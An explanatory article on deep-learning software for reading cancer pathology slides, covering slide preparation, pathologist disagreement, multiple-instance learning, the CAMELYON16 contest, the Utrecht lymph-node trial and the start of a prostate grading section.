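# AI reading of cancer pathology slides and the changing role of the pathologist

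## How cancer slides are read and how software learned to read them

Pathology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from samples of tissue, cells and body fluids. Pathologists make or confirm most cancer diagnoses, usually by examining a thin stained slice of the suspected tumour under a microscope. Many laboratories now scan those slides. Since 2016, the year of the first large contest between algorithms and pathologists, researchers and companies have trained deep-learning software (programs that learn patterns from examples) to find, grade or measure cancer in the scans. On some narrow tasks the software matches specialists. Looking at slides is only part of the pathologist's job, and how far the job is moving from diagnosis to interpretation and oversight, as is commonly concluded, depends on what else it involves.

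### From biopsy to report

When a woman has a lump in her breast, her doctor may remove a sliver of it with a needle. A fixative, usually formalin, preserves the sliver. Laboratory staff register the sample and inspect it by eye. If they receive a whole organ, they also choose which parts to process, and neither pathologists nor software will examine the rest.

Soft tissue does not cut cleanly, so the laboratory soaks it, usually overnight, in a series of chemicals ending with paraffin wax, then sets it in a wax block. A technician shaves the block into sections 3 to 5 thousandths of a millimetre thick, thin enough for light to pass through, according to Lancet Laboratories' *A guide to tissue processing* (2019). Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust's *Histopathology* (2025) likens the cutting machine, a microtome, to a meat slicer. The technician puts the sections on glass and makes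 the H&E slide by staining them with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. Most of these steps are manual, and the Manchester laboratory aims to finish every specimen within seven days unless it is complex or needs specialist tests. When an answer is needed during an operation, the laboratory can use a faster method, the frozen section, in which freezing replaces the wax. It still makes the wax version as well, according to *Pathology Reports*, an archived fact sheet from the US National Cancer Institute.

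The pathologist then examines the slide, moving between low and high magnification. The American Cancer Society's *Biopsy and Cytology Tests* lists the features to look for: cells of odd or uneven size and shape, nuclei that are large and dark because they hold extra DNA, and a loss of normal arrangement, such as distorted glands or cells growing into neighbouring tissue. The pathologist uses these features to identify the type of cancer and give it a grade, a measure of how much it differs from the tissue it arose in. Doctors choose treatment largely on type and grade, according to *Computational pathology in cancer diagnosis, prognosis, and prediction* (Verghese, Lennerz and colleagues, 2023).

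If the H&E slide leaves doubt, the pathologist orders immunohistochemistry (IHC). Technicians apply antibodies that each bind one protein, and a chemical reaction colours the places where they stick. IHC can reveal a few cancer cells in a lymph node, or show whether a tumour in the node began there or spread from elsewhere. It also guides treatment by showing, for example, whether breast cancer cells have hormone receptors and so may respond to hormone therapy.

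The pathologist then signs out the report, which means authorising it and taking responsibility for it. The treating doctor uses the report to decide on further tests or treatment, according to the Canadian Cancer Society's patient information, *Cell and tissue studies*. Pathologists often also discuss their reports at multidisciplinary meetings, where surgeons, oncologists and others plan a patient's care. Allen and Cameron, in the British textbook *Histopathology Specimens*, describe pathology as central to these meetings and expect pathologists to comment on their reports there.

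All of this is histology, the study of tissue. Cytology is the study of loose cells, such as those from a cervical smear or urine. The pathologist can judge how individual cells look but not how they were arranged in the tissue, so disturbed architecture, one of the main signs of cancer, is largely missing.

### Why experts disagree

Good pathologists looking at the same slide sometimes reach different diagnoses. In *Understanding diagnostic variability in breast pathology*, Allison, Reisch and colleagues (2014) looked for the reasons in transcripts of 16 hours of meetings where three experienced breast pathologists discussed 201 cases. Some disagreements came from poor slides or too little tissue, and some from the way the study had coded written diagnoses. When the disagreement came from the pathologists themselves, it was mostly about whether a case met the criteria for a diagnosis, most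 often in cases of atypia, where cells look abnormal but not enough to be called cancer.

*Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* (El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) shows how widely pathologists can disagree. Thirteen breast specialists from the UK and Ireland looked at digital slides of ten biopsies, chosen because they were difficult, and classified each as atypical or not. They were unanimous on two and split seven to six on two others. Some specialists treated the loss of the cells' normal orientation as evidence for atypia, and others as evidence against it. Immunohistochemistry (IHC) didn't help, because atypical and harmless lesions of this kind stain alike. The diagnosis matters to the patient because, under UK guidelines, a harmless lesion returns her to routine screening, while an atypical one leads to another procedure and, if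 that finds no cancer, yearly mammograms for five years.

On average the specialists agreed 64.1% of the time, which sounds better than it is. Between them they answered "atypical" in 84 of 130 readings, or 65%. Two people answering at random in those proportions would agree about 54% of the time. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, strips that out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

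Kappa here is (0.641 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.22, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On the scale El Sheikh and colleagues use, values from 0.21 to 0.4 are "fair" and those from 0.61 to 0.8 are "substantial". After two meetings to discuss the same ten cases, kappa rose to 0.6. On one biopsy the majority view reversed, from ten to three for atypia to six to three against it among the nine who voted the second time.

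These were hard cases, so the figures are a poor guide to most daily work. But pathologists also disagree when they read loose cells and IHC. In *Diagnostic Agreement for High-Grade Urothelial Cell Carcinoma in Atypical Urine Cytology*, 137 readers judged ten urine samples and reached a mean agreement of 51.2%, with a kappa of 0.18. For PD-L1, a protein whose level helps determine who gets immunotherapy for lung cancer, pathologists estimate what share of tumour cells took up the stain. In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, three pathologists did this for 199 cases, and all three chose the same category in 62% of them, with a kappa of 0.61.

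Disagreement on this scale is a good reason to want software that gives the same answer every time. It also makes such software harder to build and test, because the reference standard, the diagnosis the software has to match, nearly always comes from pathologists.

### From a slide to a score

Software needs a digital image of the slide. *The Rise of AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (El-Khoury and Zaatari, 2025) dates the first commercial slide scanner to 1994. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first system for primary diagnosis from scans instead of the microscope in 2017, according to *Translational AI and Deep Learning in Diagnostic Pathology* (Serag, Ion-Margineanu and colleagues, 2019).

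*Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis* puts the size of a whole-slide image at upwards of 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, or ten billion in total. Standard image networks cannot process that many pixels at once, so developers cut the image into patches, or tiles. At a common size of 224 by 224 pixels, ten billion pixels make about 200,000 tiles. Most of them may be blank glass, which the software discards. A network then scores each remaining tile from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain cancer, and a final step, called pooling, combines the tile scores into one score for the slide.

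The simplest way to teach a network what a cancerous tile looks like is to show it thousands of tiles marked "cancer" or "benign", but pathologists must first outline the tumour on slide after slide, and few have the time. The diagnosis in the patient's report requires no extra work, but it applies to the whole slide. In a prostate biopsy, the cancer may fill less than 1% of the tissue, so labelling every tile on that slide "cancer" would be wrong for nearly all of them.

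Multiple-instance learning gets round this with a simple rule. If a slide is benign, every tile on it is benign; if a slide is cancerous, at least one tile is. In the plainest version the slide's score is just its highest tile score:

slide score = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

Suppose a slide has four tiles, with scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.62 and 0.08. The slide takes the highest score, 0.62, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the software classifies it as cancer. A second slide, with tile scores of 0.04, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.07, scores 0.30 and is classified as benign. The training program then compares each slide's score with the report. Even if the reports match both classifications, the program adjusts the network to move the 0.62 tile's score closer to 1 and the 0.30 tile's score closer to 0. The other six tiles don't affect the adjustment. Its size depends on a penalty, which is −ln(score) for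 a cancerous slide and −ln(1 − score) for a benign one, or 0.48 and 0.36 here.

Early in training, the highest-scoring tile of a cancerous slide may well show a fold in the tissue or a harmless gland. But these also appear on benign slides, where training lowers their scores. Over thousands of slides, the patterns that keep a high score are those that appear on cancerous slides and not on benign ones, and nobody has had to outline the cancer by hand.

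Campanella, Hanna and colleagues (2019) made the case for this at scale in *Clinical-grade computational pathology using weakly supervised deep learning on whole slide images*. At Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, they assembled 44,732 slides from 15,187 patients, covering prostate biopsies, skin samples, and lymph nodes from people with breast cancer. They took the prostate and lymph node labels directly from the hospital's database of reports. Skin reports were free text, so a specialist had to read them and assign the labels by hand, which was still far quicker than outlining tumours. The team removed fewer than ten slides as unusable and left in the air bubbles, folds and blurred patches that any laboratory produces. They found that good results generally took at least 10,000 slides, which would have been too many to outline by hand.

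If a slide's score is the maximum of its tile scores, one misread tile can get a benign slide flagged as cancer. A prostate biopsy has about 1,000 tissue tiles at high magnification. If each benign tile had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, 63% of benign slides would have at least one. Campanella and colleagues therefore added another network that scores the slide from its most suspicious tiles taken together. Later designs mostly use attention, in which the software learns how much weight to give each tile and bases the slide score on the weighted mix. *Deep learning to assess microsatellite instability directly from histopathological whole slide images* describes this change and notes that the 2019 method also needs thousands of slides and can select tiles with little or no tumour. The underlying idea of learning from slide-level labels has lasted, and *Development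 and Evaluation of a Deep Learning Model for Ovarian Cancer* describes it as the almost universal approach.

In their 2019 study, Campanella and colleagues also trained a network on 270 slides from a public collection with hand-drawn outlines. Its AUC (a ranking measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) was 0.930 on test slides from the same collection but 0.727 on slides from their own hospital. Their network trained on reports fell less, from 0.965 on the hospital's slides to 0.899 on the public ones. The comparison supports training on large and varied data. It isn't good evidence against outlines themselves, because the report-trained network had learned from thousands of slides rather than 270, and from messier ones. Dropping the outlines mattered because it made such data practical to assemble.

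### Foundation models

Even when tumours no longer had to be outlined, each new task still needed its own large set of diagnosed slides. Enough slides can be collected for prostate cancer, but not for a rare tumour. Pathology foundation models are designed to do most of their learning from slides alone, before diagnoses are used.

Self-supervision trains a network on exercises made from the images themselves, so nobody needs to know what the tissue is. In one common form, the program makes two altered copies of a tile, by cropping, rotating or shifting the colours, and adjusts the network until it produces nearly the same list of numbers for both copies and a different list for other tiles. In another, the program hides part of the tile and the network is trained to fill it in. A network that does these exercises well over many millions of tiles must have learned to detect features such as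 glands, nuclei and inflammation, and tiles that look alike to a pathologist tend to get similar numbers.

Developers can then leave this network largely unchanged and train a small add-on for a particular task, typically an attention step of the kind just described. The add-on has far less to learn, so it can be trained with fewer labelled slides. El-Khoury and Zaatari name UNI, CTransPath and Virchow as models of this type, and PLIP and CONCH as related models trained on images paired with text. They present the approach as an answer to the shortage of labelled data, and for training it largely is, but testing the finished tool still requires slides with reliable diagnoses, which pathologists have to supply.

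### Measuring accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test marks as positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it marks as negative. Both depend on where the developer sets the threshold. With a lower threshold, the software catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. AUC, which doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, is the probability that the software ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Campanella and colleagues' prostate system reached an AUC of 0.991 in 2019, so it would rank a cancerous slide above a benign one about 99 times in 100.

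A high AUC does not guarantee few missed cancers. *Terabyte-scale Deep Multiple Instance Learning for Classification and Localization in Pathology* (Campanella, Werneck Krauss Silva and Fuchs, 2018), an earlier version of the prostate work, reported a network with an AUC of 0.977. The network missed 9.4% of the cancerous slides and raised false alarms on 3.7% of the benign ones.

If a pathologist is to skip the slides that software calls benign, the figure that matters is the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of negative results that are truly negative. It changes with how common cancer is, even if the software does not change at all. Here is the 2018 network's performance applied to 1,000 cases, with different numbers of cancers among them:

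| Cancers per 1,000 cases | Cancers missed | Benign cases called negative | NPV | NPV if every case is called negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 944 | 99.8% | 98% |
| 200 | 19 | 770 | 97.6% | 80% |
| 500 | 47 | 482 | 91.1% | 50% |

In a screening programme, where cancer is rare, an NPV of 99.8% is less of an achievement than it looks, since a program that called everything benign would score 98%. In a clinic where half the patients have cancer, the same software would be wrong about one negative in eleven. (In practice sensitivity and specificity may shift as well, because a different clinic sees different kinds of tumour.)

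All these figures depend on a reference standard that contains errors. Specialists rechecked the slides on which the 2019 systems disagreed with the label and found that the label was wrong in 37 cases, often because the scanned slide did not contain the tumour mentioned in the report. Correcting the labels raised the AUC for lymph nodes from 0.965 to 0.989. But the specialists did not recheck slides on which the software and the label agreed, so the corrections could only favour the software, and a cancer missing from both the label and the software's result would have gone unnoticed.

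### What a changed role could mean

In December 2016 the radiologist Saurabh Jha and the cardiologist Eric Topol published an opinion article in *JAMA* on how artificial intelligence would change radiology and pathology. *Radiologists and Pathologists as 'Information Specialists'*, a summary that appeared the same month, quotes their advice that radiologists "must allow themselves to be displaced by computers" to avoid being replaced by them. Jha and Topol proposed that machines take over the simpler image reading and that the two specialties merge into a single one of "information specialists", who would mainly manage the information the software extracts, consider it alongside the rest of the patient's case and advise other doctors on what to do next.

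Most of their evidence came from radiology, where scanning an accident victim can produce 4,000 images. They included pathology because it also gets information from images, but the similarity is limited. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Q&A* (2016), Jha argued that sharper scans had steadily reduced the need for subjective judgement in radiology, so that much of the work could be automated. The thirteen breast specialists in El Sheikh and colleagues' study had sharp slides and still split seven to six on two of them. In the same interview, Topol conceded that pathologists often differ and expected human oversight to matter for years, but said nobody had yet worked out how to provide it.

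The phrase "information specialist" also covers quite different jobs. In one, the pathologist has better tools but the same role. They still examine every slide and make the diagnosis, and the software helps by pointing to a suspicious spot or counting something tedious, much as an IHC stain does.

When a pathologist supervises machine diagnoses, the software gives the first diagnosis, and for some slides the only one. The pathologist checks a portion of the slides, takes the difficult cases and is responsible for all the diagnoses. A pathologist who worked this way would no longer diagnose most patients, even if they still signed the reports. Campanella and colleagues had a similar arrangement in mind when they calculated that their prostate system would let a pathologist ignore more than 75% of slides without missing a patient with cancer. They based that calculation on stored slides, and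 it did not affect anyone's treatment. Fuchs, the senior researcher, had also founded a company in the same field, Paige.AI.

The role of integrating results for treatment is closest to what Jha and Topol described. In the interview, Jha gave the example of a young athlete who faints and has an abnormal heart tracing. Someone has to weigh the tracing against genetic data and readings from a wearable device to decide whether it signals a real problem. AuntMinnie's *How can radiologists prepare for future of AI* reported that Jha and Topol later made a similar case for radiologists as "information managers". Pathologists already do some of this work. They combine the H&E slide with IHC and genetic tests, and explain the result to the doctors who will act on it, so a pathologist's presence at a treatment meeting isn't evidence that AI has changed the job. If it had, pathologists would spend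 fewer hours on slides, because software had taken over the reading, and more on what the results mean for the patient.

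## Finding breast cancer in lymph nodes, from the CAMELYON16 contest to a hospital trial

Breast cancer that spreads usually reaches the lymph nodes in the armpit first. A pathologist who examines those nodes already knows the patient has cancer, and has to find out whether it has reached the nodes and how large any deposit is. The task suits software because there is a lot of tissue to search and little to interpret. The results can also be checked unusually well, because an IHC stain can reveal tumour cells that everyone missed on the H&E slide.

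### Three sizes of deposit

Sentinel nodes are the first to receive fluid draining from the tumour. The surgeon locates them with a radioactive tracer and a blue dye, and typically removes one or two. If they contain no cancer, the other nodes probably don't either, and the patient can avoid a larger operation with serious side effects.

*Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) explains how treatment depends on the size of any deposit. Patients with a macrometastasis (at least 2 mm) or a micrometastasis (between 0.2 and 2 mm) generally need further treatment after surgery. Isolated tumour cells, which are single cells or clusters no more than 0.2 mm across, usually don't change treatment. The exception is when a patient had drug treatment before surgery, because doctors then regard any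 surviving cells as residual disease.

About two-thirds of sentinel nodes contain no metastasis. Dutch guidelines require IHC whenever the pathologist sees none on the H&E slides. Each stain costs about €25, and most of the money is spent on patients who have no metastasis.

### Eleven pathologists and two hours

CAMELYON16, a public contest that ran from November 2015 to November 2016, produced the best-known comparison between software and pathologists on this task. The organisers collected 399 slides from two Dutch hospitals, gave competitors 270 with the tumour outlined, and kept 129 for the test. They used IHC on every slide that looked negative or difficult, so the reference standard did not depend only on what pathologists could see on H&E. Of the 390 teams that signed up, 23 submitted a total of 32 algorithms.

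Eleven pathologists read the same 129 slides under a microscope, with about two hours for the whole set. Another pathologist read them on a screen with no time limit.

| Reader | Average time per slide | AUC | Cancerous slides found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best algorithm | not recorded | 0.994 | depends on threshold |
| One pathologist, no time limit | 14 minutes | 0.966 | 93.8% |
| Eleven pathologists, about two hours | 56 seconds | 0.810 (mean) | 62.8% (mean) |

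The organisers did not penalise pathologists who exceeded the two-hour limit, and the eleven pathologists took between 72 and 180 minutes each. Even so, 56 seconds is a short time to search a whole slide for a metastasis that may be a fraction of a millimetre wide. The panel found 92.9% of the macrometastases but only 38.3% of the micrometastases. Even the best pathologist missed 37% of the slides whose largest metastasis was a micrometastasis.

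They seem to have overlooked these deposits rather than misjudged them. The pathologists rated each slide on a five-step scale, from "definitely normal" to "definitely tumour", and raised false alarms on only 1.5% of the healthy slides. Yes-or-no answers with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate would give an AUC of (0.628 + 0.985) / 2, or about 0.81, almost exactly what the pathologists scored. If they had noticed the deposits but been unsure about them, they would probably have rated those slides as less certainly normal than the healthy ones, which would have raised their AUC.

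"Matched experts" covers two different results. The best of the 32 algorithms entered clearly beat pathologists who had under a minute for each slide. It roughly tied with the pathologist who took 30 hours over the set, since the confidence intervals overlap (0.983 to 0.999 for the algorithm and 0.927 to 0.998 for the pathologist), but that comparison included only one such pathologist. Only seven entries did significantly better than the time-limited panel, and the lowest AUC was 0.556, barely above chance.

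The test differed from hospital work in other ways too. Readers saw one slide per patient, with no deeper sections and no IHC to fall back on, although Dutch pathologists are used to having it. Only three of the eleven had a special interest in breast pathology. More than a third of the test slides contained cancer, with extra micrometastases included on purpose, and they came from the same two hospitals as the training slides. (Software often loses accuracy when it moves to a new hospital.)

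Google used the contest's slides to build LYNA, short for Lymph Node Assistant. *Artificial Intelligence Based Breast Cancer Nodal Metastasis Detection* (Kohlberger, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018) reports that LYNA reached an AUC of 99% on the test set and that two slides labelled normal contained micrometastases. In the reader study *Impact of Deep Learning Assistance on the Histopathologic Review of Lymph Nodes* (Steiner, MacDonald and colleagues, 2018), six pathologists read 70 slides at close to their normal pace, once with LYNA's outlines and once without. On slides with micrometastases, the outlines cut the average time from 116 to 61 seconds and raised sensitivity from 83% to 91%. The researchers all worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

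The unaided figure of 83% is more than double the CAMELYON16 panel's. The readers and slides were different, so time can't explain all of that gap, but Steiner's readers did spend about twice as long on each of these slides. Any claim that software beats pathologists at finding small deposits needs to include how long the pathologists had.

### The Utrecht trial

CONFIDENT-B tested such software in a working hospital. From September 2022 to May 2023, van Dooijeweert and colleagues enrolled 190 sentinel node specimens from 182 patients at University Medical Center Utrecht, one of the two hospitals that had supplied the CAMELYON16 slides. Each specimen included all the sentinel nodes from one side of the body, usually on about nine H&E slides. Five breast pathologists read the slides.

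The hospital alternated between the two methods every two weeks. In the control weeks, the pathologist read the H&E slides on a screen as usual. In the software weeks, a commercial program from Visiopharm analysed the slides first and outlined suspicious areas in red for high probability, orange for medium and yellow for low. The pathologist saw the outlines from the start, so this was a concurrent read. In both arms, the pathologist made the diagnosis, and every specimen in which they found no metastasis went for IHC. This protected patients and showed the researchers what the pathologists had missed.

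The software arm had 100 specimens and the control arm 90. The table shows how many deposits the pathologists found on H&E, before any IHC, and how many the software outlined. The researchers ran the software on the control specimens afterwards.

| Deposit | Software arm: pathologist with software | Software arm: software alone | Control arm: pathologist alone | Control arm: software alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
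| Macrometastases | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Micrometastases | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Isolated tumour cells | 3 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 0 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| All | 15 of 25 | 18 of 25 | 19 of 34 | 30 of 34 |

The main outcome was how often pathologists needed IHC to detect a metastasis. They needed it for 10 of 25 in the software arm (40.0%) and 15 of 34 in the control arm (44.1%). The ratio was 0.907 (95% confidence interval 0.467 to 1.654), so the raw result is compatible with anything from about half as much IHC to about two-thirds more.

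The software arm had harder cases in the raw comparison, though. Isolated tumour cells, which pathologists rarely spot without IHC, made up 11 of its 25 cases but only 7 of the 34 in the control arm. Macrometastases, which are hard to miss, made up 4 cases in the software arm and 13 in the control arm. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues corrected for size with a regression model and got a statistically significant ratio of 0.680, with an interval from 0.347 to 0.878. A cruder correction also favours the software. If both arms had contained the trial's overall mix of sizes, pathologists would have needed IHC for about 30% of metastases with the software and 53% without it.

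Correcting for size is reasonable, and the researchers had decided to do so in advance. But a result that is significant only after correction, in 59 cases, is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison would have provided. The pathologists had thought it impractical to switch methods from case to case in a busy laboratory. The most striking finding is that sensitivity for micrometastases was 30 percentage points higher with the software, based on 8 of 10 detected with it and 7 of 14 without it. That difference is not significant on its own, and if the assisted pathologists had missed two more, the sensitivities would have been 60% and 50%.

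The trial's NPV figures are even less persuasive. The NPV of the pathologists' reading was 88.2% with the software and 78.9% without, but nearly all of that difference comes from the mix of patients. In the software arm, 25% of specimens contained cancer, against 38% in the control arm. Pathologists with the control arm's sensitivity would have had an NPV of about 87% on the software arm's specimens.

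Reading time fell from 6 minutes 4 seconds per specimen without the software to 3 minutes 41 seconds with it, even though the specimens timed in the software arm had more slides. Per slide, it fell from roughly 49 seconds to 19. A researcher sat beside the pathologist with a stopwatch for only 27 of the 190 specimens, and one pathologist read 23 of those. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues advise caution, since pathologists who know that IHC will follow may search less carefully.

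The CAMELYON16 time limit may have been a fair imitation of how fast pathologists read. Specialists doing real work in Utrecht spent about as long on a slide, 49 seconds, as the contest's panel did, and unaided they found half of the micrometastases. But the contest was unfair in taking away the stain that lets pathologists read so fast.

The researchers estimate that the software saved about €3,000 in IHC, while the hospital still spent a total of roughly €33,000 on IHC during the trial. The saving is small because specimens without metastases account for most of the stains, and all of them still went for IHC. The estimate excludes the price of the software, which the hospital bought as part of a package. Companies informally suggested €1 to €3 per image. At that price, analysing the roughly 950 slides in the software arm would have used up between a third and nine-tenths of the saving.

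Van Dooijeweert has research funding from Visiopharm, and Paul van Diest, who led the research, has advised the company, according to conference disclosures by van Dooijeweert, ter Hoeve and colleagues.

### The micrometastasis that the pathologist overlooked

IHC revealed two micrometastases that pathologists had missed while using the software. One was in tissue burned during surgery, which made it unrecognisable on the H&E slide, and the software had not outlined it either. The other was visible, and the software had outlined part of it in yellow and orange, but the pathologist overlooked it.

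Van Dooijeweert and colleagues assume that the pathologist never reviewed those outlines, because yellow ones so rarely contain cancer. Yet the pathologists had told the researchers that they checked every outline on every slide unless they had already found an obvious metastasis. That is hard to believe, because an average slide had about ten false outlines, seven of them yellow, around structures such as blood vessels, nerves and harmless immune cells. A typical specimen had nearly a hundred. At 19 seconds a slide, a pathologist who checked every outline would have had less than two seconds for each, including the time to move to the next one, which was slow in the viewer they used.

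LYNA's designers had foreseen this problem. To prevent what they called alert fatigue, they showed at most three outlines on a slide unless more than three were high-confidence. This leaves much less to check but hides some weaker outlines, and the deposit overlooked in Utrecht had only weak ones.

The software also changed what the pathologists were doing. UMC Utrecht, in its own account of the trial, describes them as looking "specifically at the outlines". They still examined every specimen and made every diagnosis, so on paper their role was the same. In practice, much of the searching had become checking. If a pathologist looks only where the software points, a deposit has to get past both of them: the software must outline it, and the pathologist must then recognise it. For the micrometastases in the software arm, that comes to

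9/10 × 8/9 = 8/10

A pathologist who works this way can find only the deposits the software outlines, and will miss any of those they wrongly dismiss. The same happened with isolated tumour cells, where the software outlined five cases and pathologists recognised three.

The "software alone" figures don't show that the hospital would have done better without the pathologist, because they count any outline, of any colour, that covered a deposit whose position the researchers already knew. The software also drew ten false outlines on an average slide, so by that rule it would have flagged nearly every healthy node too. The pathologist made the diagnosis by judging which outlines showed cancer. That judgement protects well against false alarms but poorly against missed cancer, which is the more common error on this task.

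In this case the software was right and the pathologist was wrong. Because the pathologist made the final decision on the H&E slides, another safeguard had to catch the mistake. People usually defend human oversight as a guard against the software's mistakes. Van Dooijeweert told Inside Precision Medicine, for *AI Boosts Positive Lymph Node Detection in Breast Cancer*, that it was "unthinkable" for AI to diagnose cancer without a trained pathologist overseeing it, partly because of the legal and ethical consequences of an error.

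IHC could catch a missed cancer for two reasons. First, it stains cancer cells brown, which reveals clusters that blend in with the surrounding immune cells on H&E. A second pathologist with the same H&E slides and the same yellow outlines might well have skipped the same spot. Second, the laboratory applies IHC to every specimen the pathologist calls negative, so nobody has to suspect a mistake first. Someone still has to check the stained slides for brown cells, but this takes only about a minute per specimen.

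When a pathologist saw a metastasis on H&E, no further stain followed, so the trial could not detect a false diagnosis of cancer in either arm. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues consider such errors very rare, citing an earlier study of the same software. Other studies of pathologists are less reassuring. In one, *AI for pathologists* (Vazzano, Challa and colleagues, 2026), six readers working from H&E wrongly called about 4% of healthy slides cancerous, both with and without AI software.

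Van Dooijeweert and colleagues propose dropping IHC for most patients and keeping it only for those who had drug treatment before surgery, for whom isolated tumour cells matter. They estimate this would save €7,500 to €12,500 per 100 specimens, compared with €1,500 to €3,500 if every negative specimen still goes for IHC. They argue that the software outlined every macrometastasis and every micrometastasis that was visible on H&E, and that IHC is imperfect too, since the H&E and IHC sections together sample only about 10% of the tissue block.

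Without IHC, the patient depends on the pathologist's conclusion, so the proposal should be judged on how well pathologists perform with the software, not on the software's own record. Pathologists using the software found 8 of 10 micrometastases, with a confidence interval from 44% to 97%. Under the proposal, the two they missed would have stayed missed unless those patients had already had drug treatment. The researchers suggest that pathologists might search harder if they knew no stain would follow, but that would use up some of the time saved. They accept that their policy would miss a relevant deposit at some point and think the cost of IHC justifies the risk, but ten cases are too few to show how large that risk is.

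### Results from 2025 and 2026

Vazzano and colleagues at Ohio State University tested the same Visiopharm software on 172 lymph node slides from 12 types of cancer. Five pathologists and a trainee read each slide three times, at least two weeks apart.

| What the readers saw | Mean time per slide | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| H&E only | 54.7 seconds | 88.7% | 93.3% |
| H&E with the software | 42.1 seconds | 89.1% | 93.3% |
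| H&E with IHC | 26.2 seconds | 95.4% | 97.3% |

The software made the readers faster but not more accurate. Some of the speed may have come from practice, since they read the slides without the software first. IHC gave the fastest readings and the highest accuracy, but with six readers the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. The researchers had also used IHC to help set the reference standard. The reading times don't account for the cost of the stain or the wait for it, which in Utrecht ranges from a few hours to a day.

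A rival program, LYDIA, has produced better results. *Evaluating the Performance of LYDIA* (Kalykakis, Tarampoulous and colleagues, 2026), a study run largely by the program's maker, reports that four pathologists raised their sensitivity from 77.3% to 87.3% with its help, and gave fewer false alarms, on 105 slides from four types of cancer. For micrometastases, their sensitivity rose from 78.3% to 85.0%. In the larger set from which those slides came, the software alone marked 94% to 100% of micrometastases, depending on the cancer. If that held for the 105 slides, the pathologists rejected a fair number of correct outlines, and the Utrecht case was not an isolated one.

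False alarms remain the main practical obstacle. *Head-to-head comparison of two artificial intelligence tools for detecting lymph-node metastases* (2025) compared the Visiopharm program with LYDIA on slides from 455 patients with six types of cancer, including several for which the programs had no approval. Both were excellent at finding macrometastases, and LYDIA was slightly better on smaller deposits, but both raised many false alerts. Kalykakis and colleagues put LYDIA's rate in that comparison at 7.6 per slide. According to EMJ's *AI Speeds Bladder Cancer Node Detection*, a program built only for bladder cancer found every metastasis in its test set but also flagged four in ten healthy samples, a specificity of 60%.

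Newer networks do better on the smallest deposits but have not solved the problem. *Weakly supervised artificial intelligence for multi-cancer detection of lymph node metastasis* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) notes that in CAMELYON17, a follow-up contest that did include isolated tumour cells, no algorithm identified more than 34.3% of them. The paper's own model, built on the foundation model UNI, classifies slides as negative, isolated tumour cells, micrometastasis or macrometastasis. It correctly classified all the negative slides and 96% of those with macrometastases, but only 78% of those with isolated tumour cells and 70% of those with micrometastases. Since it recognised every negative slide, many of its errors are probably in judging the size of deposits. Those errors matter too, because the distinction between isolated tumour cells and a micrometastasis often determines whether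 a patient receives further treatment.

UMC Utrecht reports that its pathologists now use the software as standard for breast cancer. Meanwhile, surgeons are removing fewer sentinel nodes for pathologists to read. According to OncoDaily (2025), the American Society of Clinical Oncology's 2025 guideline advises against routine sentinel node biopsy for some postmenopausal patients aged 50 or over with small, lower-grade tumours and a clear armpit ultrasound. In December 2025, ecancer's *SABCS 2025* (2025) reported that patients with certain early breast cancers who skipped the biopsy in the BOOG 2013-08 trial did no worse over a median of five years than those who had it.

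## Prostate biopsies in three English hospitals, the Articulate Pro study

Pathologists mostly search for cancer when they read a lymph node. In a prostate biopsy, they also have to grade any cancer they find, which takes judgement, and they often disagree about the grade. The Articulate Pro study introduced commercial software for both tasks at three National Health Service (NHS) teaching hospitals in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol.

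### Gleason scores and Grade Groups

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape of its glands. In Gleason pattern 3, the cancer still forms separate glands. In pattern 4 the glands are fused or poorly formed, and in pattern 5 the cells have largely stopped forming glands. (Pathologists hardly ever use patterns 1 and 2 on biopsies now.) The Gleason score of a biopsy adds the most common pattern to the highest other pattern, or doubles the pattern if there is only one. Grade Groups sort the scores into five steps:

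| Grade Group | Gleason score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 2 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| 3 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 9 or 10 |

Groups 2 and 3 contain the same two patterns and differ only in which one covers more of the tumour. A pathologist who estimates pattern 4 at 45% reports Group 2, and a colleague who estimates it at 55% reports Group 3.

The grade helps determine whether a man has treatment. Under active surveillance, doctors monitor a cancer that has not spread and treat it only if it progresses, which spares many men the side effects of surgery or radiotherapy. Doctors also consider the stage of the tumour, the scans and the level of PSA, a protein measured in the blood, according to *Artificial Intelligence technologies to assist histopathology for prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) by NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses treatments and technologies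 for the NHS. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* explains that researchers often treat Group 1 as suitable for surveillance and Groups 2 to 5 as suitable for surgery. The boundary between Groups 1 and 2 has become less decisive, and at one of the Articulate Pro hospitals the boundary that mattered was between Groups 2 and 3.

In *A deep learning system for prostate cancer diagnosis and grading*, four pathologists graded 425 biopsies. Their agreement, measured by quadratically weighted kappa, was 0.89 between the two prostate specialists, 0.69 between the two generalists, and 0.50 to 0.59 between a specialist and a generalist. This measure weights a disagreement of two grades four times as heavily as a disagreement of one.

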